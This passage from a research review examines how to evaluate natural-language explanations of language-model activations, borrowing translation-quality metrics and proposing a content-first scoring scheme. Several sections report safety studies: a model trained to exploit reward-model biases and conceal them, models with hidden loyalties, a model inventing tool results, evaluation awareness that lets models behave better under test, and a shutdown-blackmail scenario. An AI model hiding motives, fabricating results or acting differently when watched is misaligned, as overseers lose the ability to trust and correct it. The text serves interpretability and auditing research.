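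Repeated sampling is a useful check on oracles, as it is on NLA explanations, but it can miss systematic mistakes. In one test with a planted secret word, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, although only 19% of cases met that threshold. But when Jakkli and colleagues asked what number a model was about to produce, the oracle said 10 for four problems with answers between −8369 and 2408. Agreement among repeated samples would have made that response look reliable.

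### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

An explanation that reveals why a model behaves as it does should help someone predict what would change that behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on naturally occurring behaviour. In one example, Gemma 3 27B was shown code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 attempts it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so it had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

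An AI agent ran thousands of such experiments. A second model read the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to substantially change the behaviour. It made some predictions from the transcript alone, and others with up to five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts. Random guessing would score 0.5.

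| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved the predictions of any model. More requests and more token positions did not help, and neither did extensive attempts to improve the prompts. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B.

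The NLA text usually mentioned both the edited item and the behaviour, but it explicitly connected them for only three of the 479 edits that mattered. Weaker clues were common but mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. Some improved a prediction, while others supported a plausible but wrong explanation. For example, Gemma once looked up a Twitch streamer called "xqc" although the user had not named anyone. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA text mentioned giving examples of famous streamers, which xqc is, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. With the transcript alone, it had leaned towards the right answer.

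Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four NLA case studies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the Russian replies and the misreported tool result. They described each behaviour to older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six out of ten attempts. They already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. An NLA could also still help researchers choose between the candidates. But finding a cause that a good guesser would propose anyway is weak evidence that the explanation came from the activation.

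The researchers also tested whether a model has privileged access to itself by training Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and training Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. Earlier studies of simpler tasks had mixed results.

These findings don't show that the explanations are false. The transcript always contained the feature that mattered, so the text-only reader had a good chance of spotting it. A single activation may also hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. The tools have done better on models with planted secrets, where the activations contain something unusual that is absent from the text. But if explanations add nothing when researchers can check the cause, there is less reason to trust them in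 cases where the cause can't be checked.

### Knowledge that a model uses but does not report

Bazzani and Mossing found a case in which NLA text does better than the original text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, they looked for things that would help a model predict the next word but that it may never have learned to report, and chose the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

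They then asked Qwen3-8B about each of these in 32 wordings. The model read either the document itself or only NLA explanations of its own activations at four to eight random positions in the document. For almost every wording, it was more accurate with the explanations than with the document.

This is stronger evidence than a high score alone because the explanations beat a text-only control. Both conditions used the same reader, so the difference does not come from a more knowledgeable judge. The 32 wordings make it unlikely that the result depends on one badly phrased question. The document contained all the evidence about its author that the activations could have drawn on, so the explanations must have made something explicit that Qwen did not work out when asked directly.

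It is less clear which model inferred the author's age. Qwen may have done so while reading, and the verbalizer reported it. Or the verbalizer may have recovered some of the text and made the inference itself, helped by its training on summaries written by a stronger model. A copy of Qwen trained to write the same summaries from the text could help distinguish these possibilities. The explanations also gave the reader many attempts, with eight samples from each position. For a fair comparison, Qwen could write the same number of ordinary summaries of the document and answer from those.

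The test does not transfer to stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the documents, so these facts are not latent knowledge for Opus, and an explanation can improve less on its answers. Bazzani and Mossing suggest finding other attributes that help a strong model predict text but that it cannot reliably report. This will likely become harder as models get better at describing what they read. An auditor with access to Opus could also learn the author's native language by showing it the essay. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that NLAs can reveal information a model does not report than that auditors need NLAs to find that information.

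### When language models judge the explanations

Many of these results depend on a language model to read the explanations or grade the answers, and the style of the writing may influence that model. Gemini's predictions about edited prompts became much worse when it was given NLA text, even though it still had the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models to explain their own behaviour in free text. The explanations helped weak readers predict the behaviour but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Neither result isolates the effect of confidence, since the same false claims might have misled readers as much in hesitant language.

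Bauer and colleagues could not get a language model to reliably distinguish good oracle answers from bad ones, even when they gave it explicit criteria. They recommend that researchers read samples themselves.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues show why fluency should be measured separately from how closely a text matches the activation. They used a language model to judge the coherence of texts written by their model and passages found by searching a large collection. The judge preferred the passages, but these matched the target activations much less closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.60 compared with at least 0.80 for the model's texts. A judge asked for one overall grade might have ranked the less adequate texts first.

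Length can also distort a comparison, since a longer explanation has more chances to mention the right answer. In their main comparison with an NLA, De Schamphelaere and colleagues allowed both methods about the same number of generated tokens. For the tests of latent knowledge, Bazzani and Mossing told a judge to list each distinct claim about the author only once, so repetition earned no extra credit. The judge also had to keep conflicting claims separate, and a fixed rule then gave partial credit for split answers. This left the judge less room to build a coherent story from contradictory text.

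It also helps to hide the right answer from the judge and include cases where there is nothing to find. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge look for NLA text that supported a connection between an edit and a behaviour, without telling it whether the edit had worked. The judge found support for 47% of the edits that had worked and 30% of those that had not. The first figure alone would have made the explanations seem much more informative.

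Researchers can also compare a judge's grades with their own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that two of the NLA researchers graded 186 explanations by hand on one narrow question, whether the explanation refers to the model being tested, and agreed with the automatic judge 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge's grades reflect how people would read the explanations, but it would not reveal a preference for fluent text if people have the same preference.

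## Checking claims against planted facts, interventions and audit tasks

A judge grading an explanation can use the input text to check whether a passage mentions Vienna, but not whether the model was planning a rhyme or suspected a test. To check claims about the model itself, researchers plant a fact in it and see whether the explanations reveal it, edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly, or change the conditions that should produce a belief and see whether the explanations change too. They also give explanations to an auditor and measure how much the explanations help with the audit.

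### Secret words and injected concepts

Researchers can train a model to play a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. They then know something that is probably in the model's activations but not in its text. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) confirmed that a model had learned its word by collecting 1,000 hints and having GPT-4 rate, from 0 to 100, how closely each one related to the word. This check matters because if the model had not learned the word, an explanation would be right to leave it out.

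In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing tested a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a secret word. The NLA explained the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the explanation and guessed three words, and the explanation passed if one of them was the secret word.

The NLA was trained only on activations from layer 24. For six of the words, including "snow" and "ship", its explanations still revealed the secret word more reliably when it was given activations from earlier layers. An explanation of layer 24 that omits the word may therefore be accurate, because that layer may represent the word only weakly. The explanations also mentioned the word far more often for activations from the start of the assistant's turn than for those from anywhere else.

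*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) added a strong control. It tested three versions of each of four open models with released NLAs, with each version concealing a different word: "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers had been trained only on the original models. All three versions processed the same prompts, which contained none of the words. Explanations named the version's own word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the prompt could not have produced this difference.

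Explanations can also reveal that a model is playing a secret-word game without revealing the word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search of explanations for phrases such as "guessing game" and "secret word". These phrases appeared for every secret-word version of Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, but for Gemma-3-12B only one token gave a signal. Nothing had prompted the natural language autoencoders to mention a secret, whereas Karvonen and colleagues asked their activation oracles "What is the secret word in this text?"

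Training a model to keep a secret does not guarantee that the secret is present in a particular activation. Researchers can be more certain if they put the content there themselves. Bazzani and Mossing built vectors for 58 concepts from pairs of contrasting passages. While Qwen processed ordinary documents, they added one of these vectors v to every activation h at layer 12:

h′ = h + α × m × v

Here v has length 1, m is the median length of an activation at that layer, and α sets the strength. The rest of the model ran as usual, the NLA explained the resulting activations, and a judge checked whether the explanation was noticeably about the concept. The NLA detected the concept more reliably at layers 12 and 18 than at layer 24, although it was trained only on activations from layer 24. A version that received activations from 28 layers at once was more sensitive, but Bazzani and Mossing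 note that this is unsurprising when the injection is at an early layer.

In the standard version of this test α is 1, so the injected vector is as long as a typical activation. A verbalizer that detects a signal this strong might still miss a weaker one. Both tests also check only whether the planted content appears, so an explanation that names "moon" among several invented quotations passes, as does one that contains nothing false.

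Bazzani and Mossing also set up cases where the planted fact concerns the model's behaviour. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it made up a result and did not admit it. Some explanations of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". Explanations of transcripts without an invention met the same standard about 1% of the time. This test is closer to what auditors want to know, but the results varied so much between training runs that they did not use it to compare NLAs.

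Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers plant facts by training a model on a narrow set of examples, that results can depend heavily on how they do so, and that success may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

### Steering a model with an edited explanation

Reversing a claim shows whether the reconstructor depends on it, but Dingeto stresses that this is different from the model's own sensitivity to the change. To test the model itself, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used edited explanations to alter its activations. For the couplet about the carrot, they took the explanation at the end of the first line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor R rebuilt an activation from each version, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation h:

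Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

They added it only at that token. At strengths (α) of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at about half, because some completions were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A harder test replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, so the explanation had to supply everything. This did not change Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

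The word "mouse" was in the edited explanation, so the steering may just have made the model more likely to write "mouse". This problem does not arise in the experiment where the system prompt rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of one token in the system prompt and averaged the resulting differences. Adding this average at the same token made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit did not mention a specific number, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward.

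Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading. The difference between the two rebuilt activations carries the edit's content, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers incur a penalty. In that case, the experiment shows that this part of the model's state affects its choice, but not that the state is a belief. It could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers.

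The weaker reading fits the couplet well, since nobody thinks the model was planning "mouse" before the edit. The steering shows that the reconstructor turns "mouse" and "penalty" into directions that affect the model much as the ordinary words would. This makes a private code unlikely for those words, but it is better evidence about the reconstructor than about whether the verbalizer's original claim was true. The reward experiment is also fragile, because the model's answers depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

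*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used similar edits to make a small Qwen model check its work less often. Vitenko took explanations from 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt. He replaced the last paragraph of each, which predicted what would come next, with a fixed text about continuing the calculation. He then averaged the resulting differences into one direction and added it at paragraph breaks on other problems. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points.

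The NLA rebuilt activations from mathematical reasoning poorly, with an FVE of 0.304, and one of its explanations quoted a sentence that was not in the solution. Steering can therefore succeed without an accurate explanation, and Vitenko says the results do not show that the steering needed the verbalizer's explanations at all. He did not try the same edit on generic text written by hand. If that worked equally well, the effect would come from the edit alone.

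Vitenko has better evidence for the explanations themselves. In 289 correct solutions, the explanation contained the word "Wait" 43.6% of the time when the next paragraph began with "Wait", but only 1.7% of the time when the next paragraph expressed no doubt. The model had not yet written that paragraph, so the verbalizer could not have copied the word from it, though it might have predicted from the preceding text that a doubt was coming.

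### Changing what the model should believe

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Developers usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions being tested, but this can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

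One of Anthropic's tests gives Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one transcript, Claude declined and mentioned no suspicion, but an NLA explanation contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe whether the model believed this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower such a belief and checked whether the explanations changed in the same direction. They explained 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one explanation referred to a test.

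| What the researchers changed | How they changed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of conversation | Compared 16 evaluations with real use | More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of Claude Code transcripts |
| The model's activations | Added or subtracted a direction built from a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt | Awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it, on all six evaluations tried |
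| Realism of the prompt | Had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 evaluations | Awareness was equal or lower on all 11, though several differences were within the noise |

The rates on some tests were much higher. Anthropic reports 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and 16% on a test of destructive actions where the model never mentioned being tested. The rate on ordinary Claude.ai conversations was below 1%.

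These percentages do not measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. With 50 explanations per transcript, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% per explanation would flag about 5% of transcripts, if the errors were independent. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model expressed in its own text, partly because the 50 tokens covered only a small part of a long response. But even explanations of the tokens next to an explicit mention of testing did not refer to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

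Šekrst and Geld's objection that the state may only track how artificial a prompt looks applies to all three results. Some explanations that counted as aware fit this account, including "Consistent with swebench task format". The steering result also resembles an injected-concept test, because the researchers added a direction associated with testing and the verbalizer then mentioned testing more often. This shows that the verbalizer can detect the direction, but not what the model believes when nobody has added it.

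*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that a probe meant to detect evaluation awareness can easily respond to prompt format instead. Devbunova trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. When a language model rewrote the ordinary requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt in both formats made this mistake only 7.2% of the time. However, the paper's informal "evaluation" prompts were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and the model may not have taken them for a test. A similar experiment with NLAs could show whether their explanations mention testing when a real request looks like an exam question.

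Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, which gives researchers a label for each response. They also trained it not to mention the test or the symbol in its reasoning. The table shows how often the symbol appeared under three versions of the system prompt.

| Prompts | No statement about testing | "This is an evaluation" | "This is not an evaluation" |
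|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Conversations with real users (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The column headings paraphrase the system prompts. The exam questions looked the same in all three conditions, so the model can distinguish a prompt's format from its purpose, at least when someone states the purpose. When no one stated it, the symbol mostly followed the cues of test questions, which is close to what Šekrst and Geld suspect. The symbol is only a stand-in for belief, because training created the link between them.

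### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

An audit tests whether explanations are useful without anyone deciding which claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The supposed biases ranged from favoring chocolate in recipes to discouraging people from seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide this.

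The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, in some conditions, use NLAs, sparse autoencoders or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting known biases in reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools.

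In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found explanations that connected it to "known reward model biases". The NLAs did not help it find significantly more of the individual biases. They also did not help when the auditor could search the documents that had introduced the fictional study, because a simple search found the answer almost immediately.

The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already encoded the invented study. It might have recovered "chocolate" from an activation and supplied the rest from memory. This would be just as useful to the auditor, but it would not show that the activation represented reward models. Some evidence against this explanation is that NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, although a verbalizer relying on memory should have mentioned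 them at any layer. Earlier research had also found features for reward-model bias only at the earlier layer. The secret-word test by Torrielli and colleagues avoids this problem because their verbalizers had never learned the secrets.

People also judge a translation by whether readers can complete a task with it. In the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, for example, some adequacy errors did not affect which picture was right. Someone sorting foreign news by topic can tolerate errors that would be dangerous in a medicine leaflet. The results apply to the task tested and may be weak evidence of the translation's adequacy.

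False statements do especially little harm in an audit because the auditor is looking for leads. Suppose the auditor reads 400 claims, of which 300 are false and five of the true ones mention reward models. The auditor can follow up a promising claim by asking the model more questions. A false lead wastes some time, but one good lead can be enough for the audit to succeed. A regulator who treated a random claim from the same set as a finding would be wrong three times out of four.

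A failed audit is also weak evidence that the explanations were inadequate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested other tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An agent that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little, while activation oracles beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

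Some tools provided accurate evidence, but the agent consulted them too rarely, could not separate useful output from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. An audit score therefore depends on the auditor's skill as well as the quality of the explanations.

The results also depended on how researchers had planted the behaviour. Tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had simpler training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned it from example conversations. The misaligned Haiku model had also learned about its biases from documents, so it may have been a relatively easy target for NLAs.

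### Agreement with other tools

Researchers can also check an explanation with another method that reads the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that active sparse autoencoder features generally supported their NLA explanations, even though many of the specific claims were false. The features tend to represent broad concepts, so a feature for Korean history would support an explanation whether it named the right king or the wrong one.

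Secret words allow a more exact comparison. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a secret word usually matched one feature, although "dance" matched several. If that feature is active where an NLA names the word, the two methods agree on that word.

Agreement between two methods is less convincing when both could be responding to the same misleading cue. A probe like Devbunova's first one might agree with an NLA's claim about testing because both picked up the multiple-choice format. The translation metrics had a similar problem, since a second metric often shared the first one's biases.

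The other tools may also be too unreliable to confirm anything. Donnelly and colleagues used their marked model to test three kinds of tools on activations from before the symbol appeared. The best linear probe had a median AUC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts, compared with 0.632 for the best activation oracle and 0.717 for the best version of the Jacobian Lens, which estimates what words an activation makes the model likely to produce later. Guessing would give 0.5. They built all three on the original model, which did not use the symbol, and did not test NLAs. If an NLA's output indicated that the marked model suspected a test, a contrary probe result would not be a strong reason to reject the claim.

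An NLA can also disagree with simpler tools because it reads information they cannot. Probes and sparse autoencoders look for content along fixed directions, while a verbalizer can in principle use more complicated patterns, but this flexibility also allows it to add its own inferences.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a tool whose readings researchers can test by intervention. It proposes phrases based on the prompt and the words that a simpler tool finds in the activation, then scores how closely each phrase's representation matches that activation. Swapping one concept's representation for another's shifted the model's answers in the expected direction. In one example, the model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two similar puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The tool found "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle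 and "youngest person" for the consistent one. It could therefore provide a specific check on an NLA's claim that the model had noticed the contradiction, although it is not fully independent of the text because the proposed phrases depend partly on the prompt.

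## Building a score that puts content before phrasing

Someone who has checked an explanation's claims in these ways still has to turn the results into a score. If the score adds marks for good writing to marks for content, fluent text can make up for false statements. Translation researchers met this problem in both human ratings and automatic metrics, and their remedies can be adapted to explanations.

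### Marking errors by type and severity

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of European research projects between 2012 and 2018, replaces an overall rating with a list of errors. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set out the version that became the standard for judging translation metrics at WMT. Professional translators compare the translation with the source, highlight each error, and record its type and severity. The main types are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as currency formats. Each error costs a fixed number of points:

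| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Text too garbled for anyone to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

Annotators mark at most five errors in a segment, so the segment's score runs from 0 (perfect) to 25. A segment with one mistranslated verb and two awkward phrases gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart, not because it measures how much a major error harms a reader.

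They then had professionals re-rate translations from WMT's 2020 evaluation. The human translations, which some of the original raters had placed below the machines, rose to the top:

| Human translation | Original rank | MQM rank | MQM points | Points of the best machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, B | 1st of 10 | 1st | 0.75 | 2.02 |
| English to German, A | 4th of 10 | 2nd | 0.91 | 2.02 |
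| English to German, P | 10th of 10 | 3rd | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| Chinese to English, B | 9th of 9 | 2nd of 10 | 3.62 | 5.03 |

Linguists had produced translation P by paraphrasing existing translations as heavily as they could. Freitag and colleagues think that less expert raters prefer literal wording because it is easier to check. An annotator who has to point to an error is less likely to mark a translation down just for unexpected wording. But the choice of raters probably explains much of the change, because a separate group of professionals who gave simple marks from 0 to 6 also ranked every human translation above every machine translation.

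Accuracy errors alone gave almost the same ranking as the full MQM score, because annotators rated most fluency errors as minor. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a bias. For that paper, 13 professional translators annotated English-to-Russian translations using five levels of severity, and rated accuracy and fluency separately. The human translation came third of eight for accuracy but first for fluency, a difference that a single score would have hidden. The objection is reasonable for a novel, but favouring accuracy is an advantage when scoring explanations, because their readers want to know what an activation encodes.

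MQM scores still depend on the annotators. In the Chinese-to-English ratings, the strictest rater gave an average of 6.27 points and the most lenient 3.50. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of raters of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, higher than with simpler rating methods. The time annotators spend also matters. Popov and colleagues' experts spent a median of 6.31 minutes on each segment and found an average of 4.66 errors. The original WMT annotators spent 34 seconds and found 0.65.

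Language models can do the marking more cheaply. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) describes a language model that used MQM categories to find errors in translated test questions. Most of the loss came from mistranslations, often major ones, rather than poor fluency or style.

### Pairs that differ in one error

MQM measures translations, but researchers also need to test the metrics that stand in for human annotators. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) provides a test set of 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and a worse one that contains a particular error. A metric passes if it gives the good translation the higher score. The set covers 68 kinds of error, from single changed characters to mistakes that require world knowledge to notice.

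The researchers create an omission by dropping a phrase from the source and translating what is left. The translation reads naturally but lacks that phrase, such as a list of European holidays without the "interesting cities on the Danube". They create an addition by deleting the phrase from the source and reference instead, so the full translation now contains a phrase that both lack.

Other examples can only be solved with the source. In the German sentence "Der Manager feuerte die Bäckerin", the baker is a woman, but the reference, "The manager fired the baker", doesn't specify the baker's gender, so the metric can't use it to choose between "the female baker" and "the male baker". Gain and colleagues describe a later study that ran 47 metrics on ACES. Metrics that use a reference often failed to use the source, and surface similarity to the reference skewed their scores.

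The equivalent for explanations is a pair of texts that differ in one claim, such as one that says Vienna where the other says Paris. Denamganaï used something similar, true and false accounts of conversations, but tested what a judge could learn from an explanation rather than whether a score detects an error.

### Questions about the source

A third approach asks whether someone with only the translation can answer questions about the source. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, designed it for an English speaker who needs to know whether a French translation of health advice is safe to share. A language model breaks the English source into simple facts and writes questions about them. It answers each question twice, first from the source and then from the translation after Google Translate has turned it back into English. The score is the average similarity D between the two answers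 over N questions:

score = (1/N) × Σ D(answer from source, answer from translation)

The researchers tested the method on COVID-19 texts with deliberately inserted errors. Translations with spelling mistakes averaged 0.815, while those with an altered meaning averaged 0.496. The method had trouble with changes of emphasis, such as "very small" for "small", and with added details that the source only implied.

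The gap was much smaller for errors that translation systems had made themselves. Translations with nothing worse than a neutral error scored 0.736 on average, and those with a critical error scored 0.688. Ki and colleagues also simulated a user who accepts or rejects each translation. Decisions based on the score were right 75.75% of the time, compared with 63.77% for a version of XCOMET. But a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only after about five mismatched answers, was right 74.19% of the time. The texts had 3.4 questions each on average, so this rule must have accepted nearly every translation, which makes the full method's advantage less impressive than it looks.

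*Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to literary paragraphs. In its most successful set-up, a model reads the competing translations before writing the questions, so it can ask about the points where they differ. This method picked the translation that experts preferred in 65.0% of 180 examples, compared with 62.2% for COMET, a difference of five examples. On a second collection of novels, a language model that marked errors in the MQM style did better than this method in all three languages.

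When Fernandes and colleagues used questions to evaluate translations, they ran into problems that could also affect questions about explanations. The model that wrote the questions also supplied answers, and it often copied them from whichever translation came first. When the worse translation was first, the method did worse than chance. They fixed this by discarding those answers and generating new ones from the source or reference in a separate step. Some questions also repeated a translation's error or didn't cover it.

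### A scheme for explanations

Nobody has assembled these methods into one score for explanations of activations. The scheme below is a proposal for doing so:

1. Check that the explanation meets a minimum standard of fluency. It earns nothing for exceeding it.
2. Split the explanation into claims. Give each claim a weight of 1 if it states a theme and 2 if it states a name, number or other detail.
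3. Decide whether each claim concerns the input text, the content of the activation or what the model goes on to use. Then mark it true, false or uncheckable.
4. Reverse each claim in turn to find out whether it is grounded, using a reconstructor that was not trained with the verbalizer.
5. Rate each false claim as major if it would mislead a reader about something that matters, and otherwise as minor.
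6. Give the explanation alone to a reader and ask questions with known answers, weighted in the same way as the claims.

Let T be the total weight of the true claims and F that of the false ones. Let Q be the total weight of the questions, and A the weight of those that the reader answers correctly. Then:

claim precision P = T / (T + F)

coverage C = A / Q

severity penalty E = 5 × (number of major false claims) + (number of minor false claims), up to 25

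content score = 2PC / (P + C) − E/25

The first part of the content score is the formula that combined precision and recall for neuron labels, set to 0 when P and C are both 0. The penalty uses the MQM weights, so one major false claim carries a penalty of 0.20. A false claim lowers the score twice, once through precision, which treats all false details alike, and again through the penalty, which weights serious ones more heavily than trivial ones. Anyone who objects to this overlap can report the components separately, which is good practice anyway.

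Coverage is a fair measure only if the activation contains the answers. Researchers can plant the content themselves or confirm with a probe that it is there. Some answers are easy to guess, so researchers should also subtract the score the reader gets with an explanation of an unrelated activation, as Denamganaï did.

Probes can also help judge claims. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, Dingeto found that a probe scored true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.82. The AUC rose to 0.96 when the model itself was trained further to keep the relevant content readable. Such probes cover only content that someone has chosen in advance.

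Grounding does not enter the formula, since a reconstruction can depend on a false claim and ignore a true one. Its use is in diagnosis:

| | Grounded | Not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| True | The reconstructor needs this content, so the activation probably carries it | The claim may repeat other text, or be a lucky guess |
| False | The claim may be a near miss that gives a useful clue, or part of a private code | The claim is probably an invention that the reconstructor can ignore |

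If only grounded claims earned credit, the released Qwen NLA would get almost none. Because Dingeto's test misses many claims that matter, this rule would mark explanations down for the test's weaknesses.

The parts of the scheme have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Part | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|
| Checking claims against the input text | Explanations of activations |
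| Reversing claims to measure grounding | Explanations of activations |
| Questions with known answers | Explanations of activations and translations |
| Pairs that differ in one error, as a test of the score | Translations |
| Severity weights | Translations |
| Minimum fluency | Translation theory |
| Specificity weights and the combined formula | Nowhere yet |

### The treaty explanations scored twice

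In the invented treaty example, the activation encodes a treaty, the city of Vienna and the prediction that a year comes next. Suppose judges first mark the three explanations as in the ARPA evaluations, with marks from 1 to 5 converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The clumsy explanation gets 2 for fluency and the other two get 5. For adequacy, the judges look for each piece of content. The vague explanation gets 2 for the treaty, because it mentions diplomatic history, and 1 for each of the other two pieces.

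| Explanation | Fluency | Adequacy | Average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Wrong city | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Vague | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 3 |

The explanation that moves the treaty to Paris ranks first. A fluent sentence on an unrelated subject would get 0.50, almost as much as the vague explanation. If the judges gave the clumsy explanation the lowest mark for fluency, it would also get 0.50 and rank last.

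In the proposed scheme, the treaty is a theme with a weight of 1, while the city and the coming year are details with a weight of 2 each. Each of the three has one question. Suppose a fluency mark of 2 is enough to pass.

| Explanation | Precision | Coverage | Severity penalty | Content score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Wrong city | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 2 |
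| Vague | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0/5 = 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 3 |

The clumsy explanation now ranks first because it is the only one from which a reader can learn all three things and nothing false. If the penalty for a major error were above 0.60, the vague explanation would rank above the one with the wrong city. A regulator who might act on a single sentence should probably set the penalty that high, but an auditor who can follow up each lead may prefer the explanation that gets two of the three things right.

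### Why fluency should be a minimum requirement

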